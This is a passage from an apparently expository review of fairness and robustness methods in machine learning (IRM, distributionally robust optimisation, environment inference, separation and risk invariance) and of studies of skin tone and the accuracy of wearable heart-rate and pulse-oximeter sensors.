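But the invariant rule has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. IRM can meet its condition perfectly while one set of users gets twice the error, so it cannot be relied on to equalise risk, a separate requirement known as risk invariance. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version of IRM can also miss the invariant rule on problems as simple as those that motivated the method, and can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training.

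### Methods for groups and environments without labels

Both methods require knowing which environment each training example came from. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, assume only that every group makes up at least a share α of the data. They are concerned that people badly served by a system stop using it, so that their group supplies less data and the next version serves the group even worse.

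The method considers every way of reweighting the data up to a set distance from the original, and minimises the risk under the worst one. Putting all the weight on one group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data gives its members at most 1/α times their usual weight. Hashimoto and colleagues measure distance by chi-square divergence, the average squared difference between the new weights and 1, and prove that a radius of (1/α − 1)² is enough to include every such group. For α = 0.2 the radius is 16. A group that makes up a fifth of the data and does not overlap with the rest is at a distance of only 4, so the larger radius also admits many reweightings that match no real group. In practice the engineer sets a loss threshold, and training ignores examples with losses below it and minimises the squared excess of those above.

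Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on text autocompletion, using 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand crowdworkers retyped tweets in one of the dialects with a model's help, rated the experience and said whether they would keep using the model. In a simulation based on their answers, the robust model raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using it from 0.70 to 0.85. Results for Standard American English fell slightly. The workers were assigned a dialect and were not required to speak it, so this is weaker evidence than a trial with real users.

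The guarantee covers any subset above the minimum share, including people with loose straps or older people with a particular watch. However, mislabelled examples also have a high loss, and the method cannot distinguish them from members of a neglected group. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the groups it protects may not be those with a history of unfair treatment.

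Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), by Creager and colleagues, tries to recover the missing labels:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the training examples into two environments so as to make the IRM penalty as large as possible. The same features then go with different outcomes in the two.
3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or group DRO.

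If the reference model classifies birds by their background, the second step tends to group images of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land into one environment, and the remaining images into the other. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true group labels. In detecting abusive online comments, with groups defined by the identities mentioned, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% with the group labels.

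EIIL works only if the reference model relies on the misleading feature. Creager and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in most training images but few test images. Random errors in a quarter of the labels made colour a better guide than shape during training. A model trained in the ordinary way therefore relied on colour and scored 13.8% on the test, while IRM scored 65.5% and EIIL 68.4%, out of a possible 75%. With errors in under a tenth of the labels, the reference model learned shape instead, so EIIL inferred environments based on the wrong feature and failed, while ordinary training did well.

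Many methods that train without group labels still use them afterwards to select a model. Creager and colleagues tuned every method on the comments by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used the same measure to select the final version of every method it compared, including those designed to work without group labels.

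### Results against ordinary training in 2025 and 2026

In recent tests, these methods do well when the new data are a different mix of known groups and poorly when the data come from a new environment, as one would expect from the mixture identity.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO on changed mixtures with very few examples of the rarest group. In most of their image datasets, that group had eight training examples and two validation examples. They applied the method to models that had already learned a shortcut. It raised worst-group accuracy in eight of nine cases and lowered it from 7.3% to 4.8% in the ninth. On two sets of tissue slides, where the shortcut was a colour cast that differed between hospitals, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.2% to 53.9% and from 42.1% to 75.6%. They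 warn that two validation examples are too few to choose settings reliably.

The gains extend to newer models. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapted large pretrained models for tabular data to five benchmarks. When 0.016% of one model's parameters were adjusted, average worst-group accuracy was 47.3% with ordinary training and 72.6% with a robust objective.

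In new environments, robust objectives did not reliably beat ordinary training. *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2025) compared 16 training methods on body-sensor data, testing each on people, sensor positions, datasets or periods absent from training. No method was best in every test, and ordinary training was the most accurate on new sensor positions. The test on hand gestures, using muscle signals recorded at a later time, was repeated with three signal lengths. Group DRO scored 76.8%, 74.4% and 74.9%, against 75.4%, 72.8% and 75.6% for ordinary training. V-REx, with its variance penalty, scored 62.7%, 65.2% and 76.1%, so a routine choice about preparing the data mattered more than the fairness-like objective. In *Deconfounding Causal Inference through Two-Branch Framework with Early-Forking* (2025), group DRO did worse than ordinary training on new people in two activity datasets.

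HAROOD did not include IRM. The figures usually cited for it date from 2021, and *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints them. On a test of recognising objects across photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training averaged 85.5% accuracy, group DRO 84.4% and IRM 83.5%. On another image collection, IRM scored 78.5% and ordinary training 77.5%.

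### Two devices and two groups

All of these criteria depend on how someone divides the data. Suppose a detector runs on two devices and serves two groups of people, with equal numbers of events for each combination of device and group. The table gives its error rates.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device A | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Device B | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Both devices | 10% | 10% | 10% |

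The error rate is 10% on each device and 10% in each group, so auditing by device or by group alone shows no gap and no variance. But people in group 2 face three times as many errors on device A as on device B, and the reverse is true for people in group 1.

If we treat the devices as environments, the mixture identity gives a worst-case risk of 10% over all mixtures. But in all those mixtures, each device's users are split evenly between the two groups. The risk can exceed 10% if that split changes. If a clinic gives device A only to group 2, for example, the error rate is 15%. The audits may not detect such a change across the whole market. If 80% of each device's events came from the group it serves badly, and both devices were still equally common, every average in the table would rise to 13% and both audits would still pass.

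The remedy is to treat the four combinations as the environments. The worst risk is then 15%, which group DRO can minimise directly. Hashimoto and colleagues' method would cover the same four combinations without labels for them if α were set at 0.25 or less. But each combination has only half as many events as a whole device or group, so chance affects its measured error rate more.

An audit that compares error rates only across devices also misses group disparities like that of the imaginary detector P, whose errors were equally common on every device but three times as common for one group as for another.

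| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device A | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Device B | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Both devices | 5% | 15% | 10% |

If the environments are devices, group DRO would start from two equal risks here and have no imbalance to correct, but if they are groups of people, it would shift weight to group 2 from the first steps.

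## When does robustness imply fairness between groups?

Equal error rates across devices do not guarantee equal error rates across sexes or ages, but in some problems fairness between two groups is nearly the same requirement as robustness to a particular kind of shift. Makar and D'Amour identified one such problem, in which a model that satisfies separation keeps the same risk when the mix of groups changes among people with the same diagnosis. The most accurate model with this stability also satisfies separation. Both results depend on assumptions about what causes what.

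### Disease and sex as causes of an image

One example is detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays, with sex as the sensitive attribute. This task is anti-causal, meaning that the model predicts a cause, the disease (Y), from one of its effects, the image (X). The patient's sex (A) also affects the image. Disease and sex may be correlated in the data, for example because of how a hospital recruits patients, but neither causes the other.

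Makar and D'Amour also assume that some part of the image, X*, carries all the effects of the disease (making it a sufficient statistic) and none of the effects of sex. For pneumonia, it might be the cloudy areas in the lungs. Nobody has to know in advance how to extract X*, but the image must contain enough information to do so. The last assumption, overlap, is that every combination of sex and diagnosis that will occur in use also occurs in the training data. If the training data included no men with pneumonia, for example, the model would have no basis for learning how to classify them.

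A model is risk invariant if it has the same risk in all populations that differ only in the share of each sex among people with pneumonia and among healthy people. These shares can take any value, but the overall disease rate and the kinds of image that each combination of sex and diagnosis produces stay fixed. This is a narrow kind of robustness because it does not cover changes to the images themselves, such as those caused by a new scanner.

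### Why separation keeps the risk constant

Let R(a, y) be the average loss among people in group a with label y, and let q(y) be group 1's share of the people with that label. The overall risk is

R = Σ P(Y = y) × [(1 − q(y)) R(0, y) + q(y) R(1, y)],

where the sum runs over the two labels. Only the shares q(y) differ between populations. Separation gives both groups the same distribution of scores once the label is fixed, so R(0, y) = R(1, y). The bracket is then a weighted average of two equal numbers, and changing the weights has no effect. The risk is therefore the same in every population.

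Suppose a model misses pneumonia in 10% of the men who have it and 30% of the women. If women make up 20% of pneumonia patients, it misses 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14% of cases. If their share rises to 80%, it misses 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26%. When 30% of all patients have pneumonia, this 12-point rise adds 3.6 points to the overall error rate, although the model has not changed. A model that missed 20% of cases in both sexes would miss 20% whatever the share of women, so it would miss more cases than the first model in the first population and fewer in the second.

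### From constant risk back to equal error rates

The converse also holds if the two shares can vary independently. If the risk stays constant when only the share of women among pneumonia patients changes, and the mix of healthy people stays fixed, then men and women with pneumonia must have the same average loss. The same holds for healthy people. For yes-or-no predictions scored by error rate, the result is equalised odds. For predicted probabilities, the result is weaker, because two groups can have the same average loss but different distributions of scores.

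Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, defined fairness as this kind of stability. They proved that a classifier detects cases equally often in both groups if and only if its overall detection rate stays constant as the groups' shares of those cases change. The largest possible change in the overall rate equals the gap between the groups' rates. In the example, the miss rate is 10 + 20q per cent when women make up a share q of pneumonia patients, so it can vary by 20 points, the difference between the sexes. The result extends to equalised odds when the group mix can vary separately among cases and non-cases.

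Fairness can also persist while the risk changes. Label shift preserves separation, and Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that this holds even if a disease becomes more common in only one group. For example, if a model misses 20% of pneumonia cases and raises false alarms for 5% of healthy people in both sexes, its overall error rate rises from 9.5% to 12.5% when the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 30% to 50%. Makar and D'Amour exclude such changes by holding the disease rate fixed.

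### The most accurate invariant model

A model that gives every patient the same score satisfies separation but is useless, so it matters how accurate an invariant model can be. Makar and D'Amour show that the best invariant model predicts the probability of disease from X* alone, written E[Y | X*]. In a population where sex and disease are unrelated, the parts of the image that reveal only sex give no information about disease, so no model has lower risk than E[Y | X*]. The risk of E[Y | X*], like that of any invariant model, is the same in every population, so no invariant model has lower risk in the other populations either. E[Y | X*] also satisfies separation, because the distribution of X* is the same for both sexes among patients with the same diagnosis.

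A model that also uses signs of sex can do better in the training population, because sex helps to predict disease there. Separation therefore loses some accuracy on data like the training data, but it causes no further loss if the risk has to stay constant anyway. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proved a related limit for methods that remove information about the sensitive attribute from a model's internal features. If the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, such a method cannot both remove something that an ordinary model would have used and keep everything useful for the task, so it can help only when the distribution shifts.

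### A scanner in place of sex

These proofs also hold when A is not a sensitive attribute, for example when it is the scanner that took the X-ray. The image then depends on both disease and scanner, which may be correlated because a hospital sends its sicker patients to one machine. A model that satisfies separation between scanners keeps its error rate when the hospital changes that policy. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) draws the same correspondence for environments in general. It treats the environment as the protected attribute and derives equalised odds from robustness to a shift that leaves the features for each label unchanged. The two kinds of attribute can also overlap. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) points out that traces of a hospital's equipment can count as sensitive information if the attribute is where patients live.

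But the guarantee covers only the attribute substituted for A. Separation between scanners does not imply separation between the sexes, just as the imaginary detector P worked equally well on both devices but not for both age groups. A comparison between scanners can also make a gap between the sexes look like an equipment problem. Suppose the model that misses 10% of men's cases and 30% of women's has those same miss rates on two scanners. If women make up 20% of the pneumonia patients on one scanner and 80% on the other, the overall miss rates are 14% and 26%, although the scanners do not cause the difference.

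As with group DRO, the remedy is to define groups by combinations of factors, here sex and scanner, because separation across all four combinations implies separation for each factor.

### The pneumonia experiment

Makar and D'Amour tested their results on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They kept 21,232 studies of patients who either definitely had pneumonia or had no abnormal finding, and held out 30% for testing. They then removed many healthy women from the training data, so that 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of pneumonia patients were women and 90% of healthy patients were men. In such a sample, about 79% of women and under 5% of men have pneumonia, which makes sex a very useful shortcut for predicting it.

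They trained the same neural network in four ways. One was ordinary training. The other three added a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that equals zero only when they match:

- The independence version penalises any difference between the network's internal features for women and for men.
- The separation version makes this comparison within each diagnosis.
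- The weighted version compares all women with all men, after weighting the X-rays to imitate a population in which sex and pneumonia are unrelated. The weight is P(Y)P(A)/P(Y, A), which comes to 6.6 for a man with pneumonia and 0.38 for a woman with pneumonia.

The test populations ranged from one in which women made up 10% of pneumonia patients and men made up 10% of healthy patients to one in which both figures were 95%. The ordinary network had the highest AUROC at the training mix, but its performance fell most as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened and then reversed. The weighted version did worse than the ordinary and separation versions at the training mix, but better than both in the populations least like that mix. Models whose loss varied less between populations also had smaller equalised-odds gaps.

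The separation version did worse than the weighted one on both robustness and equalised odds, even though its penalty targets separation directly. Makar and D'Amour attribute this to small samples. The network trained on batches of 64 X-rays, which contained about two men with pneumonia on average, too few to compare reliably with the women. They suggest computing the separation penalty on training and validation data, and switching to the weighted version if the two estimates differ widely.

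The experiment shows that the theory can hold with limited data and imperfect training. It is weaker evidence that real hospitals meet the theory's assumptions, because Makar and D'Amour created the shift themselves by selecting patients by sex and diagnosis. They also excluded patients with other lung conditions, some of which look like pneumonia.

Whether robustness implies fairness also depends on the test populations. In all six, the share of women among pneumonia patients equalled the share of men among healthy patients, so the two shares never varied independently. Suppose a model's miss rate were 7 percentage points higher for women than for men, and its false-alarm rate 3 points higher. With 30% of patients ill, the two gaps would cancel out (0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3), and the model's error rate would be the same in all six populations. Makar and D'Amour would have noticed the gaps because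 they also measured equalised odds. To detect them from robustness alone, a tester would have to vary the share of women separately among sick and healthy people.

### The conflict with demographic parity

Demographic parity, or independence, is incompatible with the best invariant model whenever the disease is more common in one group, for the same reason that the fall detector could not satisfy both independence and separation. In the skewed training data, a model that flags 80% of people with pneumonia and 10% of healthy people in both sexes would flag 66% of women and 13% of men. To equalise these rates, it would have to score women lower or men higher than the condition of their lungs justifies. The independence version of the network did something similar: it came to depend on sex in the opposite direction from the ordinary network. It had a smaller demographic-parity gap than the weighted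 version but was less robust.

Parity is also hard to preserve when disease rates change. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier that satisfies it at one set of disease rates can satisfy it at another only if the classifier cannot tell sick people from healthy ones at all, or if the new rates change the share of positive predictions equally in both groups. If the classifier distinguishes sick from healthy people equally well in both groups, the second case requires the disease rate to change by the same number of percentage points in each.

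Demographic parity does provide stability against a different shift, in which the groups' shares of the population change but everything within each group stays the same. Taturyan and colleagues prove that the overall rate of positive predictions stays constant under this shift if and only if parity holds. They trained income classifiers on data from California and applied them to 11 other states with different racial mixes. Their own method kept the rate closest to its target in all 11. The rate still varied a little, which they attribute to differences between the states other than racial mix.

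### Matching the criterion to the source of the bias

These criteria protect against different shifts, so a developer needs a reason to choose between them. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, start from counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had they belonged to another group. A predictor meets this requirement by using only the part of the input that the sensitive attribute does not affect. They find that the group criterion such a predictor satisfies depends on how the data became biased.

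- **Measurement error: demographic parity.** Suppose race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime, but not whether a person commits one. The recorded label is then biased, while the part of the input that race does not affect is still unrelated to race. A predictor based on that part gives both groups the same distribution of scores.
- **Selection on the label: equalised odds.** Suppose the data cover only people who had laboratory tests, and both illness and wealth make testing more likely. Selection then creates a link between wealth and illness in the data. That link runs through the label, so it disappears once the label is fixed.
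- **Selection on predictors: calibration.** Suppose a bank has repayment records only for its own customers, and both financial history and group membership affect who becomes a customer. Repayment itself depends only on financial history, so group membership adds nothing to a score based on that history.

Makar and D'Amour's experiment fits this scheme because they selected X-rays by sex and diagnosis. They found that robustness was associated with equalised odds. Calibration within groups is a form of sufficiency, the condition that invariant risk minimisation aims for. A robustness method can therefore suit one source of bias but not another.

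Anthis and Veitch checked the correspondence on a standard dataset for predicting income, adding a simulated group and each kind of bias in turn. The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for a counterfactually fair predictor.

| Source of bias | Demographic-parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | under 0.1 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection on the label | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
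| Selection on predictors | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each row, only the matching criterion is close to zero. With selection on the label, the counterfactually fair predictor was slightly more accurate on unbiased data than one that used group membership (86.6% against 85.7%), and did about as well as a predictor trained on the unbiased data. With measurement error, the counterfactually fair predictor reached only 82.0%, against 86.7% for the predictor trained on unbiased data. Anthis and Veitch prove that the counterfactually fair predictor is the most accurate on unbiased data for the two kinds of selection, but not for measurement error. For selection on the label, the proof requires the label to be equally common in both datasets.

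The correspondence between robustness and group fairness requires the link between group and label to be purely spurious, so that no part of the input reflects an interaction between the two. It also requires that causal effects don't cancel out, because otherwise a classifier could raise some people's scores because of their race, lower others', and still satisfy demographic parity on average.

The counterfactual is also hard to define. Anthis and Veitch ask whether the white counterpart of a Black defendant would have white parents, or white grandparents, and whether he would have grown up in the same neighbourhood. The counterfactual is much simpler for devices, because a person can wear two wristbands at once. Comparing their predictions tests the individual requirement directly, without relying on a group statistic.

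### When a disease looks different in different groups

Makar and D'Amour point out that heart conditions look very different in the electrocardiograms of children and adults. Every part of the recording that reflects the disease then also reflects age, so their description of the best invariant model no longer holds. Separation would still keep the risk constant, because that proof requires only stable error rates for each combination of age and diagnosis. But if the best possible detector misses 5% of cases in adults and 20% in children, the only way to equalise the rates is to miss more cases in adults.

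Such differences may or may not be unfair. *No Fair Lunch*, by Jones and colleagues, contrasts two medical examples. Breast cancer manifests differently in men and women because of natural differences in breast density, while disease in ultrasound patients looks more or less advanced because local referral policies send them for scans at different stages. The two cases have the same causal structure in the data, so a developer needs medical knowledge to tell them apart.

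In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined six ways groups can differ. The best possible predictor is guaranteed to satisfy separation in only one of them, where a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, and only if the predictor does not use group membership. Leaving group membership out of the inputs may not be enough, because a model that can infer the group from an image behaves much like one that receives it as an input. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data reflect real disparities in health. A performance gap may remain even when the model serves each group as well as the data allow.

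The relationship changes again when the input causes the label, as when a model predicts cardiovascular disease from environmental risk factors. Makar and D'Amour note that in some of these problems the best robust predictor is compatible with demographic parity. If several parts of the distribution shift together, there may be no useful guarantee. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) finds that such compound shifts leave only insufficient or trivial predictors.

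In medical imaging, enforcing separation on a model's internal features also conflicts with calibration within each group and can erase real differences between subtypes of a disease, according to *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023). If one subtype is more common in women, a network that must represent sick men and sick women identically may lose the features that distinguish that subtype.

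## Do optical body sensors fail by skin tone, by conditions of use, or by both?

Both a person's group and the conditions of use can affect readings from watches that count heartbeats with light and fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen. Skin tone, which is closely tied to race, can disturb the optical signal, as can exercise, movement and poor blood flow. There is little evidence on watches. For their meta-analysis, *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, Singh, Bennett and colleagues (2024) found 23 studies of oxygen sensors, with 59,684 people, but only four studies of pulse rate from wearables, with 176 people.

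### How a green light counts heartbeats

The watch measures heart rate by photoplethysmography. A green lamp on its back shines into the skin, and a detector beside the lamp measures how much light comes back. Blood absorbs green light, so slightly less returns when a heartbeat fills the small vessels under the skin. The returning light is mostly constant, with a small ripple from the pulse. Software finds the peaks of the ripple and converts their spacing into beats per minute (bpm).

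Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, also absorbs green light, so less of it reaches the blood and the ripple shrinks. Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026), in *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*, cite simulations in which the ripple, relative to the constant light, was up to 15% weaker in the darkest skin type than in the lightest. In the same simulations, it was over 60% weaker in people with severe obesity than in people of normal weight. Still, the review *Skin Pigmentation Influence on Pulse Oximetry Accuracy* cites an experiment in which green light gave the clearest signal at rest for every skin type, and green or blue light gave the clearest signal during movement.

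Movement adds its own fluctuations to the signal, because the sensor slides over the skin and presses on it unevenly. Rhythmic movement is a particular problem because the watch can report the rate of the wearer's steps as the pulse. *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors* (Bent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) calls this error "signal crossover". Hard exercise may also cause errors when the arm is still, since it changes blood pressure, the resistance of the blood vessels and the amount of sweat under the sensor.

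Melanin and exercise could plausibly cause more error together than separately. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* that counting peaks depends on the shape of the ripple, not its height. As an invented example, suppose the ripple has a height of 10 in a person with lighter skin and 6 in a person with darker skin. If the noise has a height of 2, the software counts both pulses correctly. If exercise raises the noise to 7, the software may still find the first pulse but lose the second. Darker skin could therefore make no difference at rest but a large difference during exercise. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

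### Six devices and no overall effect of skin tone

Bent and colleagues tested 53 people, with seven to ten in each of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. The scale runs from type 1, pale skin that always burns in the sun, to type 6, deeply pigmented skin that never burns. Participants wore four consumer devices (from Apple, Fitbit, Garmin and Xiaomi) and two sold to researchers (the Empatica E4 and the Biovotion Everion). An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, supplied the true heart rate. In each of three rounds, participants sat still, breathed deeply, walked on a treadmill for five minutes, rested and typed.

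Skin tone had no significant effect on the error (p = 0.634), while device and activity had very strong effects. The average absolute error, which ignores whether a reading is too high or too low, was about 30% higher during activity than at rest. The differences between devices were much larger, with the Apple Watch off by 4.4 bpm at rest and 4.6 bpm while walking, and the Biovotion off by 16.5 and 19.8 bpm. Errors also did not rise steadily with pigmentation. During the walk, the average error was largest in skin type 4 (14.8 bpm) and smallest in the adjacent type 3 (10.1 bpm).

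Bent and colleagues found no overall effect of skin tone, but they did find a significant interaction between skin tone and device, which they traced to the Biovotion. The outcome in their statistical model, as they write it, is the signed difference between the ECG and the device, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out, as in the study of school pupils. They also compared absolute errors, which do not have this problem. However, their table of models has no entry for the interaction between skin tone and activity, which is the one most expected from the optics.

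### The dispute over the sample and the skin scale

Colvonen (2021), in *Response To*, a published comment on the study, argued that the sample was too small to reveal interactions between skin tone and other influences, such as activity, sweat, arm hair or body mass. He was most concerned about Fitzpatrick type 6, the darkest, in which he counted nine people (the original paper lists ten). He also argued that the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors devised to predict sunburn, correlates weakly with measured skin colour, and that people within one type vary a great deal. If watches fail only on the darkest skin within type 6, the average for that type could hide the failure. He recommended measuring skin colour with an instrument.

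In *Reply*, Bent, Enache and colleagues (2021) answered that they had calculated the sample size in advance and needed 48 people to detect a medium-sized difference between skin types. They agreed that no study can prove that an effect is absent. They wrote that they had looked for an interaction between skin tone and activity, and that differences between activities explained any interaction they found. However, the reply gives no estimate of the interaction's size, and a sample large enough to detect a difference between groups is often too small to detect whether that difference changes between activities.

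On the scale, they disputed two of the three references behind Colvonen's claim of a weak correlation. They also disclosed that they had measured skin with a hand-held spectrophotometer, which records reflected light, but had left the results out of the original paper because the readings did not differ significantly even between types 1 (the palest) and 6 (the darkest). An instrument that cannot tell those two apart is not measuring skin tone well, so the result is better evidence of a problem with the instrument than with the scale. Their two visual scales agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98), but the same person had applied both.

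### A gap that appeared only with hard exercise

In *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones*, Hung, Serwa and colleagues (2025) set out to provide the missing estimate. They tested one watch, the Fitbit Charge 5, on 25 healthy young adults riding a recumbent exercise bike. Participants let their hands hang by their sides, which minimised arm movement. The reference was a chest strap that detects the heart's electrical signal.

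The researchers classified each reading by heart-rate reserve, the range between a person's resting and maximum rates. For a 26-year-old with a resting rate of 70 and an estimated maximum of about 190, 40% of reserve is 118 bpm and 60% is 142. The table gives the average absolute error in bpm, with the number of readings in brackets.

| Skin tone | At rest | Below 40% of reserve | 40–60% | Above 60% |
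|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (types 1–2) | 2.3 (8) | 4.3 (94) | 4.8 (32) | 3.5 (35) |
| Medium (types 3–4) | 3.0 (8) | 3.0 (99) | 6.0 (38) | 14.9 (28) |
| Dark (types 5–6) | 3.0 (9) | 6.7 (101) | 14.6 (42) | 16.5 (26) |

At rest, the error was practically equal across skin-tone groups. Above 60% of reserve, it was more than four times as large for dark skin as for light skin, and nearly as large for medium skin as for dark skin. The watch mostly read too low, which matters for heart patients because the American Heart Association advises them to keep their heart rate about 10 bpm below the rate at which symptoms such as chest pain begin.

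Hung and colleagues analysed the 495 exercise readings with a linear mixed-effects model:

error = baseline + skin tone + intensity + (skin tone × intensity) + person + noise.

The first four terms are fixed effects, which describe the groups. The person term is a random effect. It lets each participant's errors be somewhat larger or smaller than the group's throughout the session, so that twenty readings from one person don't count as readings from twenty people.

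The baseline is light skin at low intensity, with an error of 4.3 bpm. Dark skin adds 2.4 and high intensity subtracts 0.6, neither of them a significant change. If the two effects simply added up, dark-skinned people at high intensity would have an error of 4.3 + 2.4 − 0.6 = 6.1 bpm. The interaction term adds another 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 18.0, and brings the prediction to 17.8. The interaction for medium skin at high intensity is about the same size, at 11.8. (The abstract presents these figures as differences from light skin at low intensity, but for dark skin the model puts that difference at 13.5.)

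### How much weight can 25 people bear?

Each group had only eight or nine people, and the high-intensity results for dark skin come from 26 readings, fewer than three per person. The absolute errors in those readings average 16.5 bpm, with a standard deviation of 26.5 bpm. Since absolute errors can't be negative, a few very large ones must account for much of the average. The watch may have failed badly a few times, perhaps on one or two people, and worked well otherwise.

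The model understates the uncertainty in this result. It assumes a uniform noise standard deviation of about 11 bpm, but the observed spread ranges from 4.4 to 26.5 bpm across the cells of the table. A rough calculation using each cell's own spread gives an interaction of 10.6 ± 10.5 bpm for dark skin and 12.7 ± 9 bpm for medium skin. Both ranges are still above zero, though the one for dark skin only barely. This calculation also treats the readings as independent. The model's person term only partly corrects for this, because it shifts a person's errors by the same amount at every intensity and cannot represent someone on whom the watch fails only during hard exercise.

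The groups also differed in sex and body build. All eight people with light skin were women, compared with three of the nine with dark skin, and the dark-skinned group had a higher average body-mass index (25.5 against 22.4). The model adjusts for neither difference, so either could account for some of the gap.

Hung's result does not contradict the earlier null result, because the earlier study used lighter exercise. Bent and colleagues had people walk until they reached 50% of their maximum heart rate, about 97 bpm for a 26-year-old. With a resting rate of 70 bpm, that is only 22% of heart-rate reserve, in the lowest band of Hung's table, where skin tone made no significant difference either. The walking test could not have revealed a problem that starts at 120 or 140 bpm.

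### Three more tests of skin tone and exercise

Mulholland and colleagues present a stronger challenge. Their 28 participants cycled for 40 minutes at up to 80% of maximum heart rate, which is about two-thirds of heart-rate reserve and well into the range where Hung found large errors. The researchers measured pigmentation with a colorimeter, which avoids the disputed scale. Pigmentation had no significant effect on the errors of an Apple or a Garmin watch. For a SlateSafety armband, the difference in error between the lightest and darkest skin was only about 1 bpm. Errors became slightly smaller as heart rate rose.

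But these averages leave out the worst readings, because Mulholland and colleagues removed outliers before the analysis, between 1% and 3% of the data for each device. People with dark skin made up 36% of participants but supplied 56% to 62% of the outliers. They also accounted for 50% of the Apple Watch's unexplained missing data and 85% of the armband's, but only 33% of the Garmin's. If a device usually works on dark skin but sometimes fails completely, removing the failures makes it look fair. Hung and colleagues do not report removing outliers, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree.

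*Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types* (Icenhower, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 people walking or jogging on an outdoor track. It found no significant effect of skin type (p = 0.68) and no significant interaction between skin type and the phase of exercise (p = 0.27). Errors were largest as people started to exercise, when the watch's readings lagged behind their heart rate and were 10.8 bpm too low on average. Only seven people were in the darkest category, and both of the extreme outliers were among them, but leaving out the outlying values did not change the conclusions. Like Bent's model, though, this analysis used signed differences.

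Kostrna and colleagues tested four watches on 58 Hispanic adults as they alternated between moderate and vigorous cycling. Average errors were small, from 2.5 bpm for the Apple Watch to 3.9 bpm for the Fitbit. Skin tone interacted with exercise intensity on all four watches, but in different ways. On the Fitbit, errors shrank at higher intensity for people with darker skin, the opposite of what Hung found on another Fitbit model. On the Samsung, errors grew for people who had both darker skin and more body fat. The researchers call these results exploratory, since only four participants had type 5 skin and none had type 6.

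| Study | People with dark skin | Devices | Exercise | Interaction of skin tone and exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bent and colleagues | 19 of 53 | Six | Treadmill walking | None found, no estimate given |
| Hung and colleagues | 9 of 25 | One | Cycling, hands free | About 12 bpm at high intensity |
| Mulholland and colleagues | 10 of 28 | Three | Cycling | No interaction term in the models |
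| Icenhower and colleagues | 7 of 29 | One | Walking or jogging outdoors | Not significant |
| Kostrna and colleagues | 4 of 58 | Four | Cycling, hands on handles | Significant, direction varies by device |

The studies agree that skin tone makes little difference at rest, and those that compared devices found that the choice of device matters. Average results for hard exercise differ between studies, but the individual readings are more consistent. In three of the studies, the rare large errors came mostly or entirely from people with darker skin. Some watches probably fail occasionally on dark skin during exercise, but an error of 16 bpm is probably not typical of watches in general. None of the studies had enough dark-skinned people exercising hard to show how often such failures happen.

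### Pulse oximeters and low blood flow

A pulse oximeter estimates the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. It shines red and infrared light into a fingertip and compares how much each varies with the pulse, because blood absorbs less red light when it carries more oxygen. Skin pigment can therefore bias the estimate even when the device detects every heartbeat. In an experiment on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment weakened the red signal's response to changes in oxygen. With a weaker response, a device will tend to underestimate a fall in oxygen and read too high.

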